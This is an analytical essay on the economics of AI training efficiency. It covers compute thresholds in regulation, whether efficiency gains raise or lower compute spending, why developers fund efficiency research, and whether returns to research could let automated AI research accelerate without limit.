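Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. If a better training method halves the compute needed, a model that would have taken 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes 9 × 10^24 and falls below the threshold, though it is just as capable.

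Pretraining DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading model, took about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, 6% under that threshold, and post-training may well have taken the total over it.

Cheaper chips don't have this effect. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs $15 million to $34 million at the rates calculated earlier for two types of rented chip ($15,000 to $34,000 per 10^22 FLOP). If chip prices halved, more developers could afford such a run, but the resulting models would still be above the threshold.

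GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to Pilz and colleagues. If the compute needed for the same result falls 3× a year, matching GPT-4 three years later takes about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 10^22 if it falls 10× a year. To keep covering every model as capable as GPT-4, a regulator would have to lower its compute threshold by a factor of 27 to 1,000, and would then also cover many small developers.

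A regulator that wanted to cover only the most advanced models might have to raise the threshold instead, because more models exceed any fixed threshold as budgets grow. Pilz and colleagues favour concentrating on the largest users of compute, at least for a time, because they think the most severe risks probably come from the most capable models. But the most capable models aren't always the ones trained with the most compute. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5 but took less compute to train. Specialised models are another exception. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

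Barnett (2025), a researcher at MIRI, argues more generally that algorithmic progress may limit what governments can achieve by controlling compute. In the EU, the European Commission can partly address this by changing the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, or by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Designation requires evidence about what the model can do, which is harder to obtain than an operation count.

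### When a saving raises total spending

A halving would cut the demand for chips if developers went on training the same models. They usually want better ones, and economists call the resulting increase in demand the rebound. Its size depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. A halving cuts the price of effective compute in half. If the elasticity is a constant ε, the developer buys 2^ε times as much effective compute and spends 2^(ε − 1) times as much money. For a developer that spent $100 million before the saving, the results are:

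| Elasticity | Effective compute after the saving | Spending after the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | $50 million |
| 0.5 | 1.4× | $71 million |
| 1 | 2× | $100 million |
| 1.5 | 2.8× | $141 million |

Spending therefore rises only if the elasticity is above 1, which depends on what better models are worth. Suppose each doubling of effective compute adds $100 million to a model's lifetime profit, however good the model already is. The developer keeps adding compute until a little more would cost as much as it earns, which happens when total spending on compute reaches about $144 million. That total doesn't depend on the price of effective compute, so after a halving the developer spends the same amount and gets twice the effective compute. Spending rises if each further doubling is worth more than the one before, and falls if each is worth less.

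Amodei believes companies value better models enough to keep their spending up when training becomes more efficient. In his illustration, a $10 million model solves 40% of a set of coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. A twofold saving cuts those costs to $5 million and $50 million, but he writes that companies put the whole saving into training smarter models. In some passages he says they do this "for the same huge cost" as planned, which implies an elasticity of 1. In others he says they spend more than before, which requires an elasticity above 1.

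He wrote the essay after DeepSeek's cheap models had helped push Nvidia's share price down about 17%, and in it he argued for stricter controls on chip exports to China. That argument would be weaker if better training methods made chips less important. As the head of Anthropic, he knows first-hand how one developer sets its budgets, but the essay gives no figures for how any budget changed after a saving in compute.

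Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* reaches a similar conclusion from economic data. In its analysis, the effect on spending depends on how easily AI can replace other things that companies buy, such as labour. If AI replaces them easily, companies shift money to it as it gets cheaper, and spending on AI rises. Economists measure this ease of replacement as the elasticity of substitution, and the dividing line is again 1. While AI is a small part of the economy, the two elasticities are nearly equal.

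The essay questions the usual analogy with energy, the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total consumption. Most studies of modern energy markets find that increased use offsets only part of the savings. Better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved money, though more efficient use of water has often raised consumption.

Computers are a closer parallel. The price of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Computer spending rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then fell as a share of the economy even though prices kept dropping. Epoch AI thinks AI spending could avoid a similar decline if AI learns to do most human work. Labour receives about 60% of GDP in the United States, about 100 times as much as goes to computing hardware.

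Spending has kept rising since both essays appeared. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about 4× a year and OpenAI's about 3×. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion and called the trend a classic Jevons paradox. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says worldwide AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year.

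These figures show that savings haven't been large enough to outweigh everything else that drives spending. They don't show that savings caused the increase, because spending might have risen even faster without them. Growing revenue may also have contributed. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, and a company with three times the sales needs more chips to serve its customers. Most of the spending figures also combine training with running models for users, so they can't show how training budgets alone responded.

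The little public information about individual training runs fits the rebound argument less well. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into post-training a smaller model. In September 2026, the largest known run was still Grok 4, from the year before. Developers may have put more of their growing budgets into experiments and serving customers than into larger final runs. The best test would be to compare a developer's planned training budgets from before and after it adopted a more efficient recipe, but no developer has published those.

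### When spending would fall

More efficient training lowers a developer's spending when a better model isn't worth much more than the current one. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a voice-controlled device that has to recognise only a fixed set of commands. Once it does that reliably, better recognition of rare words is useless to its maker. If the company spends $10 million a year on retraining the model, halving the compute saves it $5 million, and it has no reason to spend that money on more training.

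Epoch AI accepts that the same could happen to AI as a whole. If progress stalled at the level of current chatbots and nearly everyone who wanted one already had it, a more efficient recipe would mainly reduce the amount of computation. Spending could also fall if developers ran short of something else they need to build a better model. In 2025 Redwood Research understood that a lack of useful practice tasks was limiting reinforcement learning. A developer with too few tasks to use more compute would save money with a better recipe until it built or bought more tasks.

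A developer that is short of money and already spends all it can raise will probably keep doing so if the compute needed for equal performance halves, and get a better model as a result. This probably doesn't describe Anthropic at present, since Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from the company's expansion that financing probably won't be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

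Regulation could also lower spending, depending on what it limits. Suppose it limited log-perplexity, as Pachocki proposed. A developer already at the limit couldn't use a halving of pretraining compute to get a lower loss, so it would save half the cost of its pretraining run, unless it spent the money on post-training or on serving more users. If regulation limited training FLOP instead, the developer would still use all the compute it was allowed, and the whole gain would go into a more capable model.

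## Why developers pay for efficiency research

Before a developer can benefit from cheaper training, someone has to pay for the research that makes it cheaper. A common argument holds that AI companies will keep paying because the reward is so large. It depends on four assumptions:

- Compute is a large part of a developer's costs.
- A saving grows with the training budget, while the cost of finding it need not.
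- The developer that finds a saving stays ahead of its rivals long enough to profit from it.
- Researchers can recognise promising ideas before the company has spent most of the money.

A simple model gives a sense of the amounts. If a training run costs B, a compute-equivalent gain of m saves B × (1 − 1/m). If the developer makes n such runs before its rivals catch up, and the research costs R, then

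profit from the research = n × B × (1 − 1/m) − R

On a $1 billion training run, a twofold efficiency gain saves $500 million and a 1.1-fold gain saves about $91 million. The model includes savings only until rivals catch up, because competition after that tends to pass them on to customers through lower prices.

### The size of the bill

Compute made up a little over half of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026, down from about 70% a year earlier. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in those six months. Revenue was $16.3 billion and the operating loss was $693 million, so operating costs totaled about $17 billion.

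Not all of this is training. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic doesn't break that figure down further, but there are estimates for three other developers. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of that compute went to the final training runs of released models, and compares the result with an earlier estimate for OpenAI. The last two columns show the simple model applied to these figures.

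| Developer | Research and training compute, about one year | Final runs | Saved by a gain of 1.1 | Saved by a gain of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | $480 million (9.6%) | $44 million | $240 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | $27 million (12.3%) | $2.4 million | $13 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | $32 million (22.6%) | $2.9 million | $16 million |

The same improvement was worth 15 to 18 times as much to OpenAI as to the two smaller companies. Whether it would have paid for a research team depends on what researchers cost. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 5,300 employees and $23.7 billion of share awards that it had yet to record as an expense, over an average of about 2.1 years. That is roughly $2 million per employee per year, on top of salary, and researchers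 probably get more than this average.

At that rate, 20 researchers cost about $40 million a year. Another $50 million for experiments brings the total to $90 million, about what a 1.1-fold efficiency gain would save on a single $1 billion run. The same team would have cost MiniMax more than all of its final runs combined.

However, the research costs more as budgets grow. A small experiment costs the same whatever the size of the final run, but developers also test ideas at a fraction of full scale, and those tests get more expensive as the final run grows. OpenAI's research budget was 23 times Z.ai's, and final runs took a similar share of both, so OpenAI's other research spending was also about 23 times as large. OpenAI may have chosen to spend more, since a company with more at stake has reason to search harder for savings.

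### Experiments cost more than the final runs

OpenAI's $5 billion is partly an estimate. Epoch AI started from press reports of documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed it was spread over two years, which raises research compute to $2 billion and the total to $5 billion. For GPT-4.5, the largest of the final runs, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of around $400 million.

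The finding that experiments take most of the spending would hold even if these inputs were far off. If the final runs had cost twice as much, they would still have taken under a fifth of the budget. Denain and Wu point out that the finding applies to money rather than FLOP, because chips often sit idle between experiments or while researchers fix a failed job. Final runs therefore probably take a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

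Newer figures cover only the total for research and training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* gives a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI in 2025. That fits with Epoch AI's later estimate that OpenAI spent roughly $17 billion on compute that year, split about evenly between research and serving users. The research and training budget nearly doubled in a year when OpenAI's new flagship had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5, so spending on experiments must have grown especially fast.

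In 2024 OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute, not counting final training runs. Even a method that made the final runs free would have saved only $480 million. Some of the $4.5 billion paid for work other than efficiency research, such as generating training text and training models that OpenAI never released, but savings on final runs clearly can't justify spending on this scale.

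A better model can be worth more to a developer than a cheaper training run. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models under six months old. The nine-month total of $33 billion in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) implies about $16.7 billion for that quarter, so the new models earned over $13 billion. Many customers would have bought the previous model without a new one, but if only a tenth of that revenue depended on the improvement, it was worth $1.3 billion in three months. A twofold efficiency gain on a $1 billion training run saves $500 million. Developers therefore have a strong reason to look for more efficient training methods, mainly to sell better models and only secondarily to make cheaper ones.

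### Choosing which ideas to try

Most ideas fail, so the savings from the successful ones have to cover the cost of testing them all. Suppose a developer planning a $1 billion run has 100 ideas. It tests each in a small experiment for $100,000, then tests the best ten at 1% of full scale for $10 million each, spending $110 million in total. If two of the ten each make training 1.1 times as efficient and the gains multiply, the run costs $174 million less, and the developer saves a net $64 million before salaries. If only one works, the run costs $91 million less, and the developer loses $19 million before salaries.

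The first round of small experiments helps only if the results hold at larger scale, and often they don't. The advantage of new optimizers over AdamW shrank in larger models, while the benefit of Canon layers became clear only in longer runs. A developer that relies on small tests will scale up some ideas that turn out to be useless and reject others that would have worked. Scaling laws fitted to several sizes reduce both kinds of error, but each additional size adds to the compute the test needs.

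An idea that passes every test can still ruin the final run. If the developer then has to start again with the old recipe, it pays for both runs. A method with an m-fold gain is therefore worth using only if the chance of failure is below 1 − 1/m, which is 50% for a twofold gain but only 9% for a 1.1-fold gain. A change that saves 2% isn't worth a 2% risk of failure. These limits are too strict for failures that engineers notice early, because they can go back to a saved copy of the model. But the limits don't account for delay. At the fastest combined growth considered earlier, halving the compute needed was worth a lead of about three months, and a failed run could easily take that long to repeat.

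Developers therefore have good reason to leave many small improvements out of their largest runs, even when tests suggest that the improvements work.

### How long the finder stays ahead

Rivals can learn from a leader by hiring its staff, reading its papers, training on its model's outputs or studying the model to infer how it works. Denain and Wu add that simply knowing something is possible helps a rival decide where to look.

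Companies can control what they publish. OpenAI cited competition as well as safety when it kept GPT-4's methods secret. Stopping employees from leaving is harder, especially in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters and courts generally don't enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Companies instead use pay to keep them. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion on paper in June 2026 and that staff couldn't yet exercise options worth nearly half that amount, which gave them a strong reason to stay.

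Companies also use high pay to recruit researchers from rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. If a recruit's knowledge made one $1 billion training run 1.11 times as efficient, the saving would roughly cover the bonus. Altman had an interest in how people saw those offers, and such recruits bring much besides efficient training methods, so the reported bonuses are only a rough indication of what the methods are worth.

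Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide the best available measure of how fast rivals catch up. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points on its Capabilities Index. Each doubling of effective compute adds about 3 points, so the gap corresponds to roughly six times as much effective compute.

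The four-month lag may be an underestimate. At the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months, so a four-month lag is consistent with an 8-point gap only if recent closed models made unusually large jumps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven on a visual test of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, although some of the extra gap could arise because outside companies run the open models badly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag had grown slightly since October 2025.

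Four to eight months leaves time for one or two large training runs, so n in the simple model is 1 or 2. A twofold gain on a $1 billion budget is then worth $500 million to $1 billion.

But the lag measures how long rivals take to match a model, and they may learn the method behind it much earlier or later. A rival that learned the method on the day the leader's training run ended would still need months to train its own model. A rival that trained on the leader's outputs might match the model without learning the method, and its own training would be no more efficient than before.

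Dwarkesh Patel thinks followers catch up mostly by using the outputs of leading models. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he argues that rivals can extract good training data from a model that the public can use, but not its developer's settings, training tricks or small changes to the architecture. Since followers catch up quickly, he concludes that data must be the main driver of progress. But followers can also hire people, read papers and make the same discoveries themselves, so their speed doesn't by itself show that data matters most. If he is right about outputs, though, a developer can keep an efficient optimizer to itself for much longer than four months, while rivals soon get the benefit of its better data.

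Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. This may help explain why MiniMax put a larger share of its budget into final runs, since copying could let it skip experiments that others had already done. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and so is MiniMax's if its video models are left out. Mint reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms, probably including other AI developers training on Claude's answers. On revenue of $33 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, so some imitators may be paying Anthropic a good deal for those answers.

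Even a short lead can be profitable. Vercel, a company whose platform gives software developers access to many AI models, reported that open models handled more than half of its text traffic in August 2026. Yet Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the money spent there, according to Yeni Şafak. But a company would struggle to keep a market advantage if its models stopped improving, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Fast imitation therefore reduces the reward for any one saving, but it also means that a leader loses more if it stops looking for the next one.

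### Whether scarcity produces more savings

DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example of a shortage leading to better methods. American export controls kept DeepSeek from buying Nvidia's best chips, so it used the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. According to Denain and Wu, the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower connections between chips. DeepSeek reports that training the model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

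That figure covers only the final run. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also excludes salaries. If the final run took the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as final runs did at the three companies in the table, that compute would have cost $25 million to $58 million in total. The $5.6 million can be compared with the cost of other final runs, but not with OpenAI's $5 billion.

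By that standard, V3 still took little compute. It used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of GPT-4o, which had come out about seven months earlier. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o is 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3 to 15 times as much. If the compute needed for a fixed result falls 3× a year, it would fall by a factor of about 2 in seven months. At 10× a year, it would fall by a factor of about 4. DeepSeek was therefore either roughly on trend or several times better. Amodei was writing about a competitor when he argued in his essay on DeepSeek that V3 was on trend, but he knew what his own model had cost. He said that Anthropic had trained the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars.

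Scarcity clearly influenced which savings DeepSeek looked for. Its engineers dealt with the H800's slow connections by having chips calculate while data was still travelling between them, and by limiting how many machines each token had to visit. These measures shorten the run without reducing the number of FLOP. The reduction in FLOP came largely from the mixture-of-experts design. That design sends more data between chips, which makes slow connections a bigger problem, so the particular shortage DeepSeek faced is a poor explanation for choosing it.

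Other cases give mixed evidence on whether scarcity drives efficiency. Meta had plenty of chips and was slow to use them efficiently. It used about 11 times as many chip-hours on Llama 3.1-405B as DeepSeek did on V3. Yet Meta later claimed a tenfold improvement for Muse Spark without having run short of chips. Magic, a small entrant with little compute, makes the boldest claim. But start-ups with no such result to report attract little attention, and large companies often keep their results secret. Published claims would therefore make scarcity appear to improve efficiency even if it had no effect.

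There is only weak evidence that a shortage of compute is a special source of savings. A shortage makes each saving more valuable but also harder to find. OpenAI's spending on experiments in 2024 was about 21 times Z.ai's entire research compute budget, so OpenAI could test far more ideas, and test them at sizes large enough to reveal gains that depend on scale. The companies with the most compute don't think they have enough, either. Anthropic says in its filing that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. It earned nearly $7 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so chips freed from training could be worth several times their rent if it used them to serve more customers. The $7 figure is an average, and the next customer may bring in less, but it suggests that large developers feel much the same pressure as small ones.

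### Savings that leak and searches that overlap

A spillover is a benefit that goes to people who didn't pay for it. Suppose three developers each make $1 billion training runs. Finding a method that halves the compute would cost $700 million, and the method would leak after one run. A developer that paid for the research would save $500 million before the leak and lose $200 million overall, so it wouldn't start. After the leak, the other two would save $500 million each on their next runs. The research would be well worth doing for the three together, but no single company has a reason to pay for it.

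If the same method cost $300 million to find, each company would gain by looking for it alone. All three might then search in secret, spending $900 million in total on what one search could have found for $300 million. The duplication has some value because research can fail. If each search has an independent 50% chance of success, three searches raise the chance that at least one succeeds to 88%. But companies that shared their failures could get much of that benefit for less.

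Rivalry can also make companies spend too much on research because a developer that uses a better recipe to win customers gains partly at its competitor's expense, so society benefits by less than the developer does. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen compared this effect with spillovers among American firms in many industries. They estimated that research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it, which means that spillovers were much the larger effect. Nobody has made the same estimate for AI training, where secrecy may cause more duplication than usual and the faster spread of dangerous capabilities would reduce the social benefit.

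### Chips already paid for, and cheaper serving

A developer that needs less compute doesn't always pay less. Large developers increasingly rent chips years ahead, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments regardless of how much capacity it uses. A better training method can't reduce those payments, but it frees chips for other work, which is useful only if the company has such work.

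A method also has to suit the chips a developer already has. Training in 4-bit numbers is worthwhile only on chips built for 4-bit arithmetic, and an architecture that saves FLOP may not train any faster if it spends more time moving data through memory. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so its engineers may have to write and tune the software for a new method several times. These constraints favour small changes to familiar designs over methods that might save far more on hardware nobody has built yet.

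Research on training also competes with research on making finished models cheaper to run. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so halving that cost would have saved about $1.2 billion. If final training runs accounted for 10% to 23% of its other compute spending, as they did at the three companies in the table, halving their cost would have saved $0.3 billion to $0.7 billion. At OpenAI in 2024, halving the cost of serving customers would have saved $900 million, while halving the cost of final training runs would have saved $240 million.

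Savings on serving are also less risky to pursue. Engineers can try a change on a small part of the traffic, withdraw it if answers get worse, and start saving money the same day, while a new training method has to wait for the next run. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI engineers claim to discover way to cut inference costs in half*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's engineers had found a way to halve the cost of running its models. This is the engineers' own claim, but even a fraction of that saving would be worth a lot to a company that uses about half of its compute to serve users.

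Customers are also pushing developers toward efficiency. The Business Times' *OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI compete for more cost-efficient AI models* (2026) describes companies that limited their use of AI after receiving bills of millions of dollars a month. OpenAI responded by promoting GPT-5.6 as finishing more work with fewer tokens, and SpaceXAI claimed that Grok 4.5 was twice as token-efficient as comparable models. Developers may make training less efficient to reduce token use, for example by adding reinforcement learning that teaches a model to give shorter answers.

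## Whether more research keeps finding savings

Even a developer with strong reasons to look for savings will find few if good ideas are running out. Economists measure how quickly ideas run out with the returns to research, r. Doubling the total research done so far multiplies training efficiency by 2^r, which is about 2.3 if r = 1.2 and about 1.6 if r = 0.7. The difference in r matters more for larger savings.

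| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in efficiency from doubling cumulative research | 2.3× | 1.6× |
| Growth in cumulative research needed for a tenfold gain | 7× | 27× |
| Yearly gain if cumulative research triples each year | 3.7× | 2.2× |

Savings continue at a steady yearly rate only if research keeps growing. A company that does the same amount of research every year adds 10% to its cumulative research in the eleventh year, which raises efficiency by 12% if r is 1.2 and by 7% if r is 0.7. So far research has grown fast. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that leading developers' staff and their compute for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. No company can triple its staff for long, but AI systems might take over the research.

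### When AI does the research

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a toy model in which a fixed stock of chips runs AI systems that do all of the research. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many systems. But each doubling takes more research than the last, because the easiest ideas are gone. If the next doubling takes three times as much research, twice as many systems need 1.5 times as long, and progress slows down. If it takes only 1.5 times as much, they finish in 75% of the time, and progress speeds up without new chips or people. At r = 1, each doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the last, so the pace stays constant.

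With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. If the first takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency still rises about 30-fold in under a year. With r = 1.2, each takes 11% less time than the last, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after about nine months. In reality, r would fall as research approached some physical limit, but nobody knows how much progress would come first.

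The threshold is 1 only if doubling efficiency also doubles the amount of research. That would require AI that can do every research task, extra researchers who are useful without extra chips for their experiments, and improvements that benefit developers without months of waiting for a new model to train. The number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run a model, while most estimates of r measure the compute needed to train one. Better training can help by producing smaller or more capable models, but Eth and Davidson accept that training figures are not a direct test of the condition.

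In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) drops the assumption that AI can do everything. He divides research into many interdependent tasks and lets AI do a growing share of them. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited compute raises research output only about sixfold, given the value he uses for how well one task can substitute for another, because the tasks left to humans limit output. Automating more tasks without improving efficiency isn't enough either, because the same chips have to cover more work. In his model, progress therefore keeps accelerating only if two returns each exceed 1, one for efficiency and one for the range of tasks that AI can do.

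### How researchers estimate r

The usual starting point is a formula from growth economics:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is efficiency, I is research input per year, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as efficiency rises, and λ measures how much researchers working in parallel duplicate one another. If efficiency and input both grow at steady rates, the right-hand side must stay constant, so β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of I. The returns to research, r = λ/β, therefore equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

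Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied the formula to several kinds of software. For computer vision, they took the nine-month halving time from the earlier ImageNet study and measured research by counting the people who wrote relevant papers. Dividing the growth rates gives 1.45. To allow for chance, they also started with a very wide range of possible values and used the data to narrow it, which gave a median of 1.44.

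| Field | Measure of research | Estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | Authors of papers | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (SAT) | Authors of papers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Stockfish, a chess program | Tests of proposed changes | 0.8 | standard error of 0.15 |

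The first four estimates each rest on a single average rate of progress, so nobody can check whether the formula fits those fields. Stockfish has 255 data points, over which its efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 2.4, but fitting the formula to the whole history gives 0.83, which is on the other side of the threshold. The simple ratio is reliable only when both quantities have settled into steady growth, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a neural network.

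Counting authors is also a crude way to measure research, because it gives a newcomer the same weight as a leading scientist and leaves out the growing supply of chips for experiments. Erdil and colleagues applied the same approach to US productivity, where the data are much better, and couldn't rule out that their measure of research had no effect.

None of these estimates is for language models. Eth and Davidson started from similar figures and raised them to allow for post-training and for new capabilities that efficiency measures miss. Their best guess was 1 to 4, which they lowered to 0.5 to 2 if the stock of chips is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues get 1 for language models by dividing the log of yearly growth in efficiency by the log of yearly growth in research, both of which are threefold. In October 2026 Tadepalli put the returns for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45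 to 2.52. His estimate for the range of tasks is 3.45, but its interval also extends below 1. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations.

### Two errors in opposite directions

Underestimating the rate of efficiency progress means underestimating r. If research triples each year, the 1.57× a year that Patel and Han measured in small models gives an r of 0.4, a rate of 3× gives 1, and Ho's best guess of 10× gives 2.1. In his survey for Epoch AI, Ho says that replacing the older 3× with 10× should raise estimates of r several-fold. By this formula it only doubles them, but that is still enough to take many of them past the threshold.

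In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress keeps accelerating, compared with 24% for all of his other inputs together. Acceleration continued in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

Ignoring scale dependence has the opposite effect. As the comparison of LSTMs and Transformers showed, an old invention can save more each year just because developers train larger models. The usual estimates of r attribute that growth to research. If training compute stopped growing, those savings would stop growing too, however many AI researchers there were. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that progress might be half as fast with constant training compute, which would halve r. Forethought is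 generally confident that an intelligence explosion is possible, but accepts that this "could very plausibly block" it.

Correcting both errors by these amounts would bring r back to about 1, but neither correction is well established. The evidence for scale dependence comes mainly from tiny models, and it may not apply to savings from better data. After his review, Ho considered a software explosion less likely than before, but he still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

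### Whether researchers can do without more chips

Developers spend more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of chips, each researcher would have fewer chips to test ideas on.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute it took to develop 36 pretraining methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the methods that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled each year. But about half of the 36 could have been developed with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2, or on no more than eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

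Half of the methods may account for much less than half of the savings, though, because a few large changes seem to have produced most of the past gains. The yearly doubling also matters more when research speeds up. If the compute needed for each compute-intensive innovation doubles with each year's worth of progress, and AI researchers fit five years of progress into one, that requirement would rise 32-fold in that year while the supply of chips stayed the same.

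Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well researchers can replace chips. It is high if more researchers can make up for missing chips, and near zero if each is useless without the other. Suppose every useful experiment needs one researcher and 1,000 chips. A developer with 100 researchers and 100,000 chips can run 100 experiments at once, and hiring a million AI researchers wouldn't change that number.

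Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for leading AI developers and got opposite results with two models. In the basic model, researchers and compute can easily replace each other, so a shortage of chips need not stop an acceleration. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier-scale experiments, the elasticity was about zero. Their data on wages and research compute were limited, and Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The choice between the models depends on how often researchers have to test an idea at close to full size.

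Researchers who work on large models say that changes that look good in small models often don't in large ones. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 and described many such changes. Good ideas can also look unhelpful in small tests. Training GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time. According to Josephson, multi-query attention looked unimportant when its inventor tested it in 2019 because small models rarely run short of memory.

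Josephson also relays Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed although few organisations can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a leading developer's "small" experiments may now be large enough to reveal gains that depend on scale. An experiment on a few hundred H100s is tiny next to a final run, but far larger than anything most researchers could run a few years ago. If he is right, developers need their small experiments to keep growing, which would be difficult with a fixed stock of chips.

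### Replies to the bottlenecks

Eth and Davidson suggest several ways to cope with the shortage of chips. Better training methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could waste less compute by catching bugs beforehand, choosing more informative experiments and stopping each one as soon as the result is clear. They could also switch to work that needs little compute, such as improving prompts and the software around a finished model. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute, which suggests that small experiments can replace many large ones.

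These answers would reduce the problem but not remove it. A test at 10^22 FLOP takes the same compute however good the recipe is. Predicting how one chosen recipe will scale is also easier than choosing among hundreds of untested ones, some of which have steeper curves. Better prompts can make a model more useful, but they don't change the compute needed to train it. Eth and Davidson themselves halve their range for r to account for the bottleneck from fixed hardware.

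They consider training time a smaller obstacle. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. As long as each run is somewhat shorter than the last, the wait for new models delays an acceleration but doesn't prevent it. However, part of every saving then goes into shorter runs instead of more capable models.

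Data is a more serious concern, because much of the past savings seems to have come from selecting good human writing or paying experts to produce more. Once AI systems surpass the best experts, nobody can supply better examples, and the systems have to create their own. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating, because it would delay each step by about the same proportion. If every doubling of efficiency takes 50% longer than it otherwise would, each can still be quicker than the one before.

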